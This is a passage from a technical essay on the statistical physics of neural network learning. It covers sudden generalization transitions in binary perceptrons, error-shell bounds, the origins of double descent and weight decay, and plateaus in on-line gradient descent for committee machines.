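This happens because the result depends on both how many wrong students there are and how fast the examples eliminate them. A student with k wrong signs out of N has an overlap of 1 − 2k/N with the teacher, which determines its error ε. It gets each example wrong with probability ε, so the probability that it has not been eliminated after P examples is (1 − ε)ᴾ. For N = 100 the numbers are as follows.

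| Wrong signs | Number of such students | Error | Expected survivors of 100 examples | Expected survivors of 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.4% | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 15 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 25% | 53,000 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33% | 600,000 | 0.0009 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 50% | 0.08 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

After 100 examples, huge numbers of wrong students still fit the data, and most of them are wrong about a third of the time. After 150 examples, the expected total number of wrong students that still fit is below one. The error drops suddenly instead of passing gradually through 5%, 2% and 1%, because students with small errors don't keep fitting the data longer than the others. A student with a single wrong sign already has an error of 6.4%, and there are only 100 such students.

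For large N, write d for the fraction of wrong signs. The logarithm of the expected number of survivors, divided by N, is

s(d) + α ln(1 − ε), with s(d) = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d).

Physicists call s the entropy and the second term, with its sign reversed, the energy. Close to the teacher, the entropy is roughly d ln(1/d) while the error is about 0.64√d, which is much larger, so these students disappear early. The last students to disappear have about 15% of their signs wrong and an error of 25%. They disappear at α = 1.448, and above that load only the teacher is left. With continuous weights, there are always more students closer to the teacher, so the error keeps shrinking without jumping.

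As with Gardner's volume, the average number of survivors is larger than the typical number. The replica calculation corrects for this and puts the jump at a load of about 1.245, where the error of a typical consistent student falls from about 25% to zero. No method could do much better, because identifying the N signs takes N bits and each label carries at most one, so the load must be at least 1.

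The storage capacity of the binary perceptron is 0.83 examples per weight, and above that it almost certainly cannot fit random labels. Between 0.83 and 1.245, a perfect fit is therefore strong evidence that the labels follow a rule. Yet a typical student that fits perfectly in this range still gets at least a quarter of new inputs wrong.

Researchers checked every possible student by computer for up to 32 weights, and the results were consistent with a jump at 1.245, although systems this small cannot show a sharp jump or fix its position to three decimals. In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz (1993) used replicas to calculate sudden drops in two-layer networks as well.

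### Enough data, but no fast way to the answer

Above a load of 1.245 the data determine the teacher's weights, but finding them can still be hard. An exhaustive search would find them, but with 1,000 weights there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

Biehl explains the difficulty with a simplified version of the calculation, in which training is very noisy and the student sees correspondingly more examples, so the loads are on a different scale. Noisy training tends to settle where the free energy, here α times the error minus the entropy, is lowest. The perfect student has the lowest free energy once the load reaches 1.69. A second, worse minimum remains at an overlap well below 1, separated from the perfect student by a barrier, and disappears only at 2.08. Between these two loads, a student that improves step by step can get stuck in the worse minimum. Researchers saw this effect in simulations, where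 they varied the load up and down and found that the outcome of training depended on where it had started.

Training without noise has the same two stages. *Understanding Machine Learning via Exactly Solvable Statistical Physics Models* (Zdeborová, 2021) puts the jump at 1.245 and a second threshold at 1.493, from which a fast algorithm called approximate message passing finds the teacher. The algorithm repeatedly revises an estimate of every weight using the examples, and the same theory predicts its progress. It starts with an overlap near zero and climbs to the nearest maximum of the free entropy, which is the free energy with its sign reversed. Below 1.493, that maximum is the poor one, so the algorithm doesn't find the teacher.

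Zdeborová labels the region between the two thresholds "hard" and compares it to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point although ice would be more stable. For a perceptron with 1,000 binary weights, about 1,245 examples determine the answer, and about 1,493 let the algorithm find it. So 20% more data removes the need for an impossibly long search. These figures show with unusual precision how much extra data can replace computation, and a builder whose data came from a binary teacher could use them to plan how much to collect.

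### Bounds from error shells

Mathematicians proved part of this without replicas. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) proved that at a load of 2.0821 the probability that any wrong student survives approaches zero as the perceptron grows. Its numerical results suggested that this also holds down to a load of about 1.5. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin) lowered the proven load to 1.448. It also showed that below this load the expected number of survivors grows exponentially with the number of weights, so a proof based on that expected number cannot go lower.

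Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, turned the argument into a general method. Sebastian Seung and Naftali Tishby, two of the physicists behind the 1990 calculation, were among the authors. A standard bound of the VC kind treats every student with an error above ε as if its error were exactly ε, so that each survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. This greatly overstates the chances of students that are wrong half the time. The new method instead sorts the students into shells by their true error. If shell j contains Qⱼ students with error εⱼ, the expected number of survivors outside a given shell is

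sum over the outer shells of Qⱼ (1 − εⱼ)ᵐ.

When this sum is small, every student that fits the data very probably lies within the given shell. For large networks, the condition reduces to comparing entropy and energy as functions of the error. The largest error at which the entropy still matches the energy is an upper bound on the error of every student that fits the data. This bound is a theorem, and it holds for the worst such student as well as the typical one.

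For the binary perceptron, the physicists' approach gives the whole learning curve, in which the error jumps to zero at 1.448 examples per weight. The older bounds guarantee a perfect student only after a number of examples proportional to N^(3/2), where N is the number of weights. For 1,000 weights, that is about 34,000 examples instead of 1,448, and the ratio grows with N.

This approach requires knowing how many students have each error, which depends on the distribution of the inputs and usually on the teacher. A second example in the paper shows how much the teacher can matter. Each student is now a rule that outputs yes if every input on its list is 1, and the N inputs are set by fair coin tosses. Suppose the true rule has an empty list, so it always outputs yes. Every wrong rule then errs on at least half of all possible examples. Each example rules out about half of the inputs that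 could still be on the list, so generalization becomes perfect after about log₂ N examples, or ten for N = 1,000. If the true rule instead always outputs no, rules with long lists are almost always right. Examples rarely expose their errors, and the bound on the error falls slowly, with no jump. The set of rules and the distribution of inputs are the same in both cases, so someone who does not yet know the true rule cannot tell which curve applies.

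Haussler and colleagues acknowledged this, calling their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They listed estimating the entropy from data as an open problem and said that any practical use would depend on it. They also had no settled version of the theory for students with continuous weights, where the number of students in a shell is infinite.

### Which curves are possible

In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Tishby had already tried to say in general when learning is gradual and when it is sudden. They distinguished smooth networks, in which both the weights and the output vary continuously, from all others. In smooth networks, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. In the others, it can jump, provided the student can represent the teacher's rule exactly.

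In the error-shell picture, the classification depends on how quickly the number of students falls close to the teacher. Suppose that their entropy falls in proportion to εʸ as the error ε goes to zero. The energy in this region is about αε.

- If y = 0, the two balance at an error proportional to 1/α, the familiar gradual curve.
- If y lies between 0 and 1, the error is still a power of α, but it falls faster, as 1/α^(1/(1 − y)).
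- If y is greater than 1, students close to the teacher are so scarce that the error jumps to zero. For the binary perceptron y is about 2.

At y = 1 exactly, the error can reach zero smoothly at a finite load or fall exponentially, depending on finer details.

Seung and colleagues built their classification on the simpler calculation that uses the average number of survivors. They checked this calculation against the replica results for perceptrons and found very good agreement when the student could represent the rule. They assumed the agreement would hold for networks with more layers.

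If no student can represent the rule, which is the more common situation in practice, the approximation generally fails. Seung and colleagues found that adding noise to the training can lower the generalization error in such cases. Haussler and colleagues gave the student a binary teacher but required a minimum fraction of the student's signs to be wrong, which set a floor on its error. With a floor above 1.2%, the jump disappeared from their bound and the curve became gradual. When they added noise to the inputs instead, a sudden drop remained up to a floor of about 2%. These figures describe the bound and not necessarily the true error, but they suggest that a small mismatch between student and task is enough to remove the jump.

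### A proof for the best possible student

The replica results for the teacher-student perceptron stayed unproven for almost thirty years. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the formula for the Bayes-optimal case. Their theorem covers a single layer with almost any output function and any distribution of independent weights, with or without noise in the labels. It gives the lowest error achievable by any method. It also gives the overlap between the teacher and a student drawn at random from the weights that are plausible given the data, which confirms the random student's curve.

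The proof transforms the problem step by step into N separate, easily solved problems, each with one unknown weight and one noisy measurement of it, and tracks the change in free entropy at each step. This works because the student uses the true distribution of the teacher's weights and the true rule that produces the labels. The teacher is then statistically equivalent to any other plausible student, and the overlap between two such students hardly varies from one draw to the next. Replica symmetry, an assumption in the original calculation, is therefore correct here. The storage problem for binary weights has no teacher, and a full proof came only later.

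Barbier and colleagues put the jump for binary weights at 1.249, slightly above the older figure of 1.245, and confirmed 1.493 for message passing. They assumed that the student knows the two distributions, to isolate the limits that come from too little data or too much noise. They noted that the task can only be harder without that knowledge. The theorem is thus a limit on what is possible, and it doesn't give how much worse a student with wrong assumptions may do.

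Zdeborová reports that, for continuous weights, logistic regression comes very close to the Bayes-optimal curve if one setting, the penalty on large weights, is tuned. Logistic regression is a standard method that needs no knowledge of the teacher, and engineers have long tuned this penalty by trying several values on held-out data. The exact theory shows that little improvement is possible in this model, but engineers would have found the same setting without it.

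### What the builder did not have

In 1992, a learning curve was the right tool for someone with 5,000 labeled images of handwritten digits who wanted to know whether to collect 5,000 more. To use the exact curve, they would first have had to specify a teacher, meaning a network of known form that produces the correct labels. No such network existed, because people had labeled the digits and no perceptron reproduces their judgment exactly. The overlap R, from which everything else in the theory follows, was therefore undefined.

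The builder would also need to know the distribution of the inputs. Neighboring pixels are similar, and most random patterns of pixels look nothing like a digit, so a model with independent inputs describes images poorly. Even the number of weights per example is hard to interpret. Haussler and colleagues mention experiments on handwritten characters in which networks generalized well from considerably fewer examples than they had weights. But in the perceptron model, with random inputs and continuous weights, even the best student is wrong a quarter of the time when there is one example per weight.

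If the error can jump, the location of the threshold matters a great deal, because the error before it gives little warning. A builder with a binary network at a load of 1.2 would see an error above 25% and could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that more data would bring only slow progress. The values 1.245 and 1.493 apply to one kind of teacher and one kind of input, and the theory offered no way to compute the corresponding values from a real data set. The builder could only train on 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 images, measure the error on held-out images, and extend the curve by eye. This method requires no model of the teacher or the input distribution, but it would miss a jump that lay beyond the data.

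The question was still open in 2021, when Zdeborová asked how many of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 are really needed, and whether any excess is due to the networks or to the algorithms that train them. Both questions have exact answers for a perceptron learning from a teacher. Zdeborová wrote that to answer them for images, the theory would have to cover realistically structured data, several wide layers, and training by gradient descent, the method engineers use to reduce the training error step by step.

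## The peak in test error when parameters and examples are equal in number

The students described so far all improved with more examples, but a perceptron trained by the pseudo-inverse method can get worse. This method uses linear regression. It treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers and chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the labels and the weighted sums of the inputs. If many weight vectors match every label exactly, it chooses the shortest.

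With random inputs and a large perceptron as teacher, this student's test error falls to 33% at a load of 0.62, rises to 50% at a load of 1, and falls to 21% at a load of 2. At the peak, the student fits every training example but does no better than chance on new inputs, while Hebb's rule misclassifies only 29% of them.

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the peak to simulations published in 1989 by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, three researchers at the French electronics company Thomson-CSF. Also in 1989, in *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, the three connected the poor results to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix and proposed two remedies. A year later, Manfred Opper and three colleagues calculated the curve for very large perceptrons and proved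 that the student improves as soon as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from 1. The calculated curve for the perceptron with the largest margin has no peak, so the peak depends on the training method as well as on the amount of data.

### How the fit amplifies noise

A student with two weights shows the cause. Suppose the labels are now ordinary numbers, the teacher's weights are (1, 1), and the student is trained on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). The correct labels are 2 and 1.9, but the second is mistakenly recorded as 2. The only weights that fit both labels are then (2, 0), so an error of 0.1 in one label has moved each weight by 1. The error grows tenfold because the inputs are nearly the same, and the second weight is the difference between the labels divided by the 0.1 difference between the inputs.

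Fitting both examples gives worse weights than fitting only the second or adding a third. The shortest weights that fit the second example alone are about (1.10, 0.99), which is close to the teacher, partly because the teacher happens to point in nearly the same direction as that example's input. If we add a third example, the input (1, −1) with its correct label 0, no weights fit all three labels, and the best compromise is about (1.03, 1.02).

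In a network with N weights, the eigenvalues of a matrix A take the place of the small divisor. Entry (i, j) of A is the product of entries i and j of each input, summed over all examples and divided by N. Each eigenvalue a measures how much the examples vary along one direction in the space of weights. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², an exact fit adds a squared error of σ²/a in that direction.

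Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, used the known distribution of these eigenvalues for random inputs. At load α, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)². The smallest is about 0.17 at a load of 2 and 0.0024 at a load of 1.1. With σ² = 0.25, the noise therefore adds an error in the worst direction of about 1.5 at a load of 2 and 105 at a load of 1.1. For comparison, the teacher's squared weight in a typical direction is 1.

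Averaging over all directions gives the excess error, the expected squared difference between the outputs of student and teacher on a new input. In units where the teacher's outputs have variance 1, it is

σ² / (α − 1) for α > 1,

(1 − α) + σ²α / (1 − α) for α < 1.

Above a load of 1, noise is the only source of error. Below it, the examples cover only a fraction α of the directions. The shortest solution is zero in the remaining directions, which adds 1 − α to the error, and noise adds further error in the directions the examples cover.

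For σ² = 0.25, the excess error at a load of 0.5 is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. At 0.9 it is 0.1 + 2.25 = 2.35, at 1.1 it is 2.5, and at 2 it is 0.25. A student that ignores the data and always answers zero has an error of 1, so near the peak a trained student does worse than one that learns nothing. Before the peak, the error is lowest at a load of 0.5, and it does not return to that level until the load reaches 1.33. A builder with 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples would therefore get a lower error by training on only 500 of the examples.

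These formulas hold for large N, but the peak also occurs at finite N. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) derived the exact test error for Gaussian inputs at any size, and it is infinite whenever P and N differ by at most one.

The same mechanism produces a peak in the pseudo-inverse classifier's test error even when the teacher's labels contain no errors. No weighted sum can equal +1 or −1 on every input. The best one leaves 36% of the variance of the labels unexplained, and that remainder acts as noise in the student's training.

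### How much weight decay is best

Weight decay adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the training error, so that every training step also shrinks the weights a little. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, worked out its effect in each direction. If the teacher's squared weight in a direction is u², the error there is

(λ²u² + σ²a) / (λ + a)².

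The first term is the error from shrinking the weights, and the second is the error from the noise that remains. Their sum is lowest at λ = σ²/u² for every eigenvalue. When the error is averaged over possible teachers, the best weight decay is the variance of the noise divided by the teacher's mean squared weight. It does not depend on the number of examples (if the training error is a sum over them) or on how the inputs are distributed.

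In the numerical example the best λ is 0.25. In the direction with eigenvalue 0.0024, this reduces the error from 105 to 0.99, because the student gives up on the direction instead of fitting noise. The average over all directions becomes

½ [ 1 − α − σ² + √( (1 − α − σ²)² + 4σ² ) ],

which falls steadily as the load grows. At loads of 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 2 the error is now 0.64, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.18. The peak is gone.

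The choice of λ does not have to be accurate. At a load of exactly 1, the best value gives an error of 0.39, and half or twice that value gives 0.42. A value ten times too small gives 0.75, and one ten times too large gives 0.63. If a builder tries a series of values, each four times the last, one of them will be within a factor of two of the best and give an error of at most about 0.42.

Stopping the training early has a similar effect. Krogh and Hertz had shown that a direction with eigenvalue a takes about 1/a units of time to learn, so the student learns the noise-amplifying directions last. After ten units of time, the error in a direction with eigenvalue 1 has settled at its final value of 0.25. The error in the direction with eigenvalue 0.0024 is 1.01, and would reach 105 if training continued. In *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (1992), Krogh and Hertz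 found that when the teacher makes errors, the generalization error starts to rise after a certain training time, and that weight decay equal to the noise variance suppresses the rise. Bos and Opper later described early stopping exactly in *Dynamics of Training*.

Krogh and Hertz also tried weight decay on a real problem, NetTalk, in which a network learns to pronounce English words from their spelling. Their network had a hidden layer of 40 units and about 8,400 weights, and they trained it on between 400 and 5,000 words. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on new words, and it lowered the share of wrong sounds by a smaller amount. They used λ = 0.00008 and reported that 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave basically the same curves. They did not calculate these values from their formula, which requires the noise variance and the mean squared weight of a teacher, because this problem had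 no teacher.

### The return of the peak as double descent

The physicists plotted error against the number of examples. Someone who has a fixed data set and chooses the size of the network would instead encounter the peak as the number of parameters changes. Loog and colleagues credit Robert Duin with the first such curves on real data, in 2000. In 1998, Marina Skurichina and Duin had shown that adding pure noise features can improve a classifier that has as many features as examples, because the extra features move it away from the peak.

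Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) made the peak famous in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, where they named the curve "double descent". They trained a two-layer network, whose first layer was random and fixed, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As they added features, its error on new digits fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the network could not classify at all, and then fell below its earlier minimum. They also trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 images. With ten outputs per image, this network had 40,000 numbers to fit, and its error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave a similar curve.

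Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to a decrease in the length of the weight vector. A larger network has more ways to fit the data exactly, and some of them use smaller weights, which give a smoother function. When they fitted ten points on a line, the scaled length of the weight vector was 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother. They believed that ordinary training of neural networks also favors small weights. There was considerable evidence for this but no general proof.

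Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues ran experiments on deep networks in 2019. In their image classifiers, the peak was clear when 15% of the training labels were wrong and mostly disappeared when the labels were clean. One would expect this from the linear formula, in which the height of the peak is proportional to the noise.

By then few people remembered the earlier work. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a widely read summary of these experiments, credited Belkin and colleagues with the discovery. Loog and colleagues wrote their letter to correct the record, though they acknowledged that the new findings went well beyond linear regression. The credit has since shifted somewhat. Loureiro's (2025) lecture slides, *A Statistical Physics Perspective on the Theory of Machine Learning*, put the date 1991 beside "double descent".

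Belkin and colleagues offered some reasons why the peak had gone unnoticed. Statisticians who used flexible models almost always added a penalty or smoothing, which flattens the peak. People who trained neural networks stopped training when the error on held-out data stopped falling, which also flattens the peak. The peak is also narrow, so someone who tries only a few network sizes can easily miss it.

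### What engineers lost

Builders who chose weight decay without the theory lost very little. Krogh and Hertz cited a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton as evidence that weight decay helps, and presented their own work as an explanation. A builder who did not want to try several values could use a shortcut that relied only on measurements of the builder's own network and required no knowledge of the noise. In *A simple trick for estimating the weight decay parameter*, Rögnvaldsson (1998) suggested training once without weight decay, stopping early, and dividing the length of the gradient at that point by twice the length of the weight vector. The result is roughly the weight decay that would keep the weights where early stopping left them.

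A more serious problem is that an engineer who used the linear model of 1990 to choose a network's size would have kept the network small. In that model the student and the teacher each have one weight per input, so a larger student also has a larger task to learn. With the number of examples fixed and σ² = 0.25, the error is 0.25 when there are half as many weights as examples. Past the peak it never falls below 0.75, and it approaches 1 as the number of weights grows.

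To get the modern result, Belkin, Hsu and Xu had to vary the size of the student separately from the size of the task. Their teacher has 100 weights, and the student uses a random selection of the 100 inputs. The inputs it leaves out act as additional noise. With 40 examples and label noise of variance 0.04, the squared error on new labels is 1.04 if the student uses no inputs, about 26 if it uses 38, and 0.67 if it uses all of them, so the largest student does best. But a smaller student can do better if the builder knows which inputs matter. When the teacher's squared weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a student with only the 14 most important inputs has an error of 0.12, while the student with all 100 is still at 0.67. So even in this improved linear model, large students do best only when nobody can pick out the useful inputs in advance. That is a fair description of images and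 text, but the model does not show that it holds for them.

The physicists also did not draw the modern conclusion that networks with more weights than examples can generalize well. Krogh and Hertz extended their argument to networks with hidden layers and wrote that good generalization "should not be expected" with fewer examples than weights, which agreed with what they called current folklore. By 1991, though, some users of multilayer networks had begun to report that large networks generalized about as well as small ones, and sometimes better.

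Arguably, the neglect did more harm than this suggests, because the textbooks were wrong for a long time. The usual account held that a model with too many parameters fits the noise in its data, so error on new data falls and then rises as the model grows. An influential 1992 paper applied this to neural networks and, as *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) recounts, claimed that wider networks vary more from one training set to another. In 2001 a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Opper's 1990 curve was a counterexample, because its error falls again on the side of the peak where the model fits the training data perfectly. If statisticians had known about it, they might have taught that overfitting is worst near one particular model size, and students might have been less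 afraid of large networks. *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, a recent review, concludes that double descent weakens the rule of thumb that larger models overfit more.

A network that fits its training data perfectly may do well or badly on new examples. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* reports that, after long training, larger networks did better when the labels had little noise and smaller ones did better when the labels had a lot. Belkin and colleagues also estimated that a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly, more than many of the networks then used on it had, and they thought the U-shaped curve of test error was the better guide for networks too small to fit the data exactly. An engineer who knew about the peak in 1990 would have had a reason to try a network well past it, but would still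 have had to train that network and a smaller one to find out which was better.

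## Training dynamics of two-layer networks

A single perceptron can represent only rules that depend on the sign of one weighted sum. To study more capable networks, physicists usually used the committee machine, in which K perceptrons, called hidden units, each output +1 or −1, and the network outputs the majority value.

A committee machine outputs the majority vote of its hidden units, so a training label gives only the outcome of the vote. With three hidden units, four of the eight possible combinations of votes produce any given label, so 100 examples leave 4¹⁰⁰ combinations open. In *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, Monasson and Zecchina calculated how many of these combinations some choice of weights can produce, for committees whose hidden units each see a separate share of the inputs. Their result suggests that a large committee with K hidden units can store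 about 5.1√(ln K) random labels per weight, compared with 2 for a perceptron. When such a committee learns from a teacher of the same form, its error at first falls smoothly as about 1.2/α, where α is the number of examples per weight. When α reaches the order of K, only one combination of votes is left, and they conjectured that the error then drops to 0.62/α, the same as for a perceptron chosen at random from those that fit the examples.

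### Why hidden units first act alike

If every hidden unit receives all N inputs, the units are interchangeable, because swapping the weights of two units does not change the output. Schwarze and Hertz found that the error of such a committee levels off above zero while the number of examples is proportional to the number of inputs. The error drops suddenly once the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights, which is K times larger for a committee with K hidden units. Every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally before the drop, but matches a single teacher unit after it, a change physicists call specialization.

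Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr studied the threshold in a smoother network in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*. A soft committee machine adds up the outputs of its hidden units, each of which applies g(x) = erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1, to its weighted input sum x. If g were a straight line, the output would depend only on the sum of the units' weight vectors, so specialization would not help. Because g is nearly straight for small x, identical units can reproduce most of the teacher's output, and specialization improves only the small part that depends on the curvature.

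In a network with two hidden units, let Δ be the difference between a student unit's overlaps with the two teacher units. For small Δ, specialization lowers both the error and the entropy by amounts proportional to Δ². Adding examples increases the weight of the error reduction but not that of the entropy loss. Δ therefore stays at zero until there are enough examples for the error reduction to outweigh the entropy loss, then grows continuously as more are added.

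With three or more hidden units the change is abrupt, because positive and negative values of Δ are no longer equivalent. Biehl and colleagues solved the case of very noisy training, which needs a high load to offset the noise. For five hidden units, the specialized state first appears at a load of 44.3 times the training temperature and has the lowest free energy from 46.6. The unspecialized state remains stable up to 62.8, so training can get stuck there, as in the hard phase of the binary perceptron. The range of loads where this can happen is wider in larger networks. With 100 hidden units, specialization is favorable from a load of about 69 times the temperature, but the unspecialized state remains stable up to about 1,260. Simulations with 50 inputs showed the same kinds of transition at moderately low temperatures. For committees that vote, *Generalization in large committee machines*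 (Hertz and Schwarze, 1993) found in an approximate calculation that the unspecialized state persists however large the training set is.

The shape of g also matters. In *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, Afanah and Rosenow (2026) studied large committees of rectified linear units, now standard in deep learning, which output x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They found that these units specialize gradually, starting at 0.57 examples per weight when training has no noise, but they assumed replica symmetry without testing its stability. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* that the transition for such units can become abrupt when data is limited, so it isn't settled whether the transition is always gradual.

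### Equations for gradient descent

These calculations describe typical weights but not how training reaches them. In the mid-1990s, two groups analyzed gradient descent for training that uses each example only once, although a common complaint about the early physics of learning is that it never analyzed gradient descent at all. *Learning by on-line gradient descent* (Biehl and Schwarze, 1995) derived exact equations for a single unit and for some networks with a hidden layer. For the single unit, the error decays exponentially if the learning rate is small enough, and above a critical rate the student can never learn the rule perfectly. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla) solved the soft committee machine for any number of hidden units in the student and in the teacher.

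Let J₁, …, J_K be the weight vectors of the student's hidden units and B₁, …, B_M those of the teacher's. The input ξ has N independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sums are xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ in the student and yₙ = Bₙ·ξ in the teacher, and the error is half the squared difference between the two outputs. After each example, gradient descent changes the student's weights by

Jᵢ → Jᵢ + (η/N) δᵢ ξ, with δᵢ = g′(xᵢ) · (teacher's output − student's output),

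where η is the learning rate. The order parameters are the overlaps Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ between student vectors, Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ between student and teacher, and Tₙₘ = Bₙ·Bₘ between teacher vectors. Only Q and R change during training.

To find how R changes, multiply the update by Bₙ. The overlap Rᵢₙ grows by (η/N) δᵢ yₙ. Multiplying two updated student vectors gives the change in Q, which includes a term (η²/N²) δᵢ δₖ ξ·ξ. Since ξ·ξ is close to N, this term is also of order 1/N. Each example therefore changes the overlaps very little, and over many examples the random fluctuations average out. With time measured as t, the number of examples seen divided by N, the overlaps of a very large network follow

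dRᵢₙ/dt = η ⟨δᵢ yₙ⟩,

dQᵢₖ/dt = η ⟨δᵢ xₖ⟩ + η ⟨δₖ xᵢ⟩ + η² ⟨δᵢ δₖ⟩.

The angle brackets are averages over the next input. Because the student has never seen that input, its weights are independent of it, and the sums x and y are jointly Gaussian with variances and covariances given by Q, R and T. The right-hand sides therefore depend only on the overlaps, and the equations are closed. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, wrote out all the averages. The equation for R, for instance, needs only averages of the form

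⟨g′(u) v g(w)⟩ = (2/π) · [ C_vw (1 + C_uu) − C_uv C_uw ] / [ (1 + C_uu) √( (1 + C_uu)(1 + C_ww) − C_uw² ) ],

where u, v and w are any three of the weighted sums and C_uv is the covariance of u and v. The generalization error is also a function of the overlaps:

ε = (1/π) { Σ arcsin[ Qᵢₖ / √((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Qₖₖ)) ] + Σ arcsin[ Tₙₘ / √((1 + Tₙₙ)(1 + Tₘₘ)) ] − 2 Σ arcsin[ Rᵢₙ / √((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Tₙₙ)) ] },

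with each sum running over all pairs of units. If student and teacher have two hidden units each, there are three different values of Q and four of R. Seven differential equations then describe the whole course of training, whether the network has a thousand inputs or a million.

### Two hidden units learning from two

Suppose the teacher's two weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. The student starts with small random weights and has a learning rate of η = 0.1. Its output is initially close to zero, and its error is ⅓.

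At first the error drops quickly as both student vectors turn toward the sum of the two teacher vectors. By about t = 50, each student vector has an overlap of about 0.41 with each teacher vector, and the error is about 0.012, or 3.5% of its initial value.

The error now stays almost constant for a long time. The two student units compute nearly the same thing, and this symmetric arrangement is an unstable fixed point of the equations. If each student unit is slightly closer to a different teacher unit, these differences grow exponentially. For small η, the time constant of this growth is 15.2/η, here 152, whereas the student settled onto the plateau with a time constant of about 17.

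The plateau lasts longer when the initial differences are smaller. In a network with 1,000 inputs, random weights give differences of about 0.01. These have to grow roughly twentyfold to have much effect, which takes three time constants, or about 450,000 examples for a network with 2,000 weights. In their plot of the three-unit case, Saad and Solla started with overlaps no larger than 10⁻¹². With overlaps that small, the two-unit plateau would last until about t = 4,000. The error is a poor predictor of when the plateau will end, because the growing differences do not affect it to first order.

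After the escape, each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises toward 1 and its overlap with the other falls toward 0. Finally, the error decays exponentially, by a factor of ten each time t increases by about 260.

A student with fewer hidden units than the teacher goes through similar stages but ends with an error above zero. In large networks, each missing unit adds about 0.0075 to the final error. This is only 4.5% of the error that would remain if the student did not fit that teacher unit at all, because the student's units together reproduce the nearly linear part of the teacher unit's response.

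Saad and Solla compared their formulas for small learning rates η with numerical solutions of the full equations. The length of the plateau was proportional to 1/η, as predicted. Larger learning rates also left the student vectors longer than predicted, which raised the error on the plateau. This comparison tests the small-η approximation, not the full equations. Sebastian Goldt and colleagues proved the equations for the overlaps in 2019, as Gabrié and colleagues describe.

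### Optimal learning rates and the natural gradient

This work came closer to engineering control than the capacity and learning-curve calculations did, because its equations contain the learning rate η, which anyone training a network has to choose. A higher rate shortens the plateau, but above a maximum rate the student can't converge to the teacher's weights. When the student and teacher each have K hidden units and K is large, Saad and Solla's formula for this maximum simplifies to √3π/K, or about 5.4/K. For small η, the time constant for leaving the plateau is then about 2πK/η. If that formula still holds when η is a fixed fraction of the maximum, the length of the plateau grows in proportion to K².

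A student with fewer units than the teacher has to lower its learning rate toward zero to reach the lowest possible error. Saad and Solla kept the rate constant until specialization began, at t₀, and then reduced it in proportion to 1/(t − t₀)ᶻ. Convergence required 0 < z ≤ 1 and was fastest at z = ½. In *Two Approaches to Optimal Annealing*, Leen, Schottky and Saad later worked out how the best late-stage schedule depends on the number of hidden units.

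To use such a schedule, a builder has to know when specialization begins. In the model, this can be seen from R, the overlap with the teacher, but a builder with no teacher sees only that the error has stopped falling. The error also stops falling when a student of this kind has reached the best level its current learning rate allows. Lowering the rate helps in that case, but on the plateau before specialization, halving the rate doubles the wait. A builder could still learn from the theory that a flat error curve does not prove training has finished, and could try waiting longer or raising the rate, but could not use the theory to calculate how long to wait on a real problem.

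Other work optimized the whole training rule, not only the learning rate. Vicente and Caticha's *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks* derived the rule that reduces the error most with each example, and showed in simulations that it had much shorter plateaus than ordinary gradient descent. Rattray and Saad's *Globally optimal on-line learning rules for multi-layer neural networks* (1997) instead maximized the total reduction in error over training, and gave an example in which the rule that is best at each step may do poorly. This is plausible on a plateau, where the student's first steps toward specialization hardly lower the error. But optimizing over all of training requires predicting its course, and therefore knowing the teacher's form and the distribution of the inputs.

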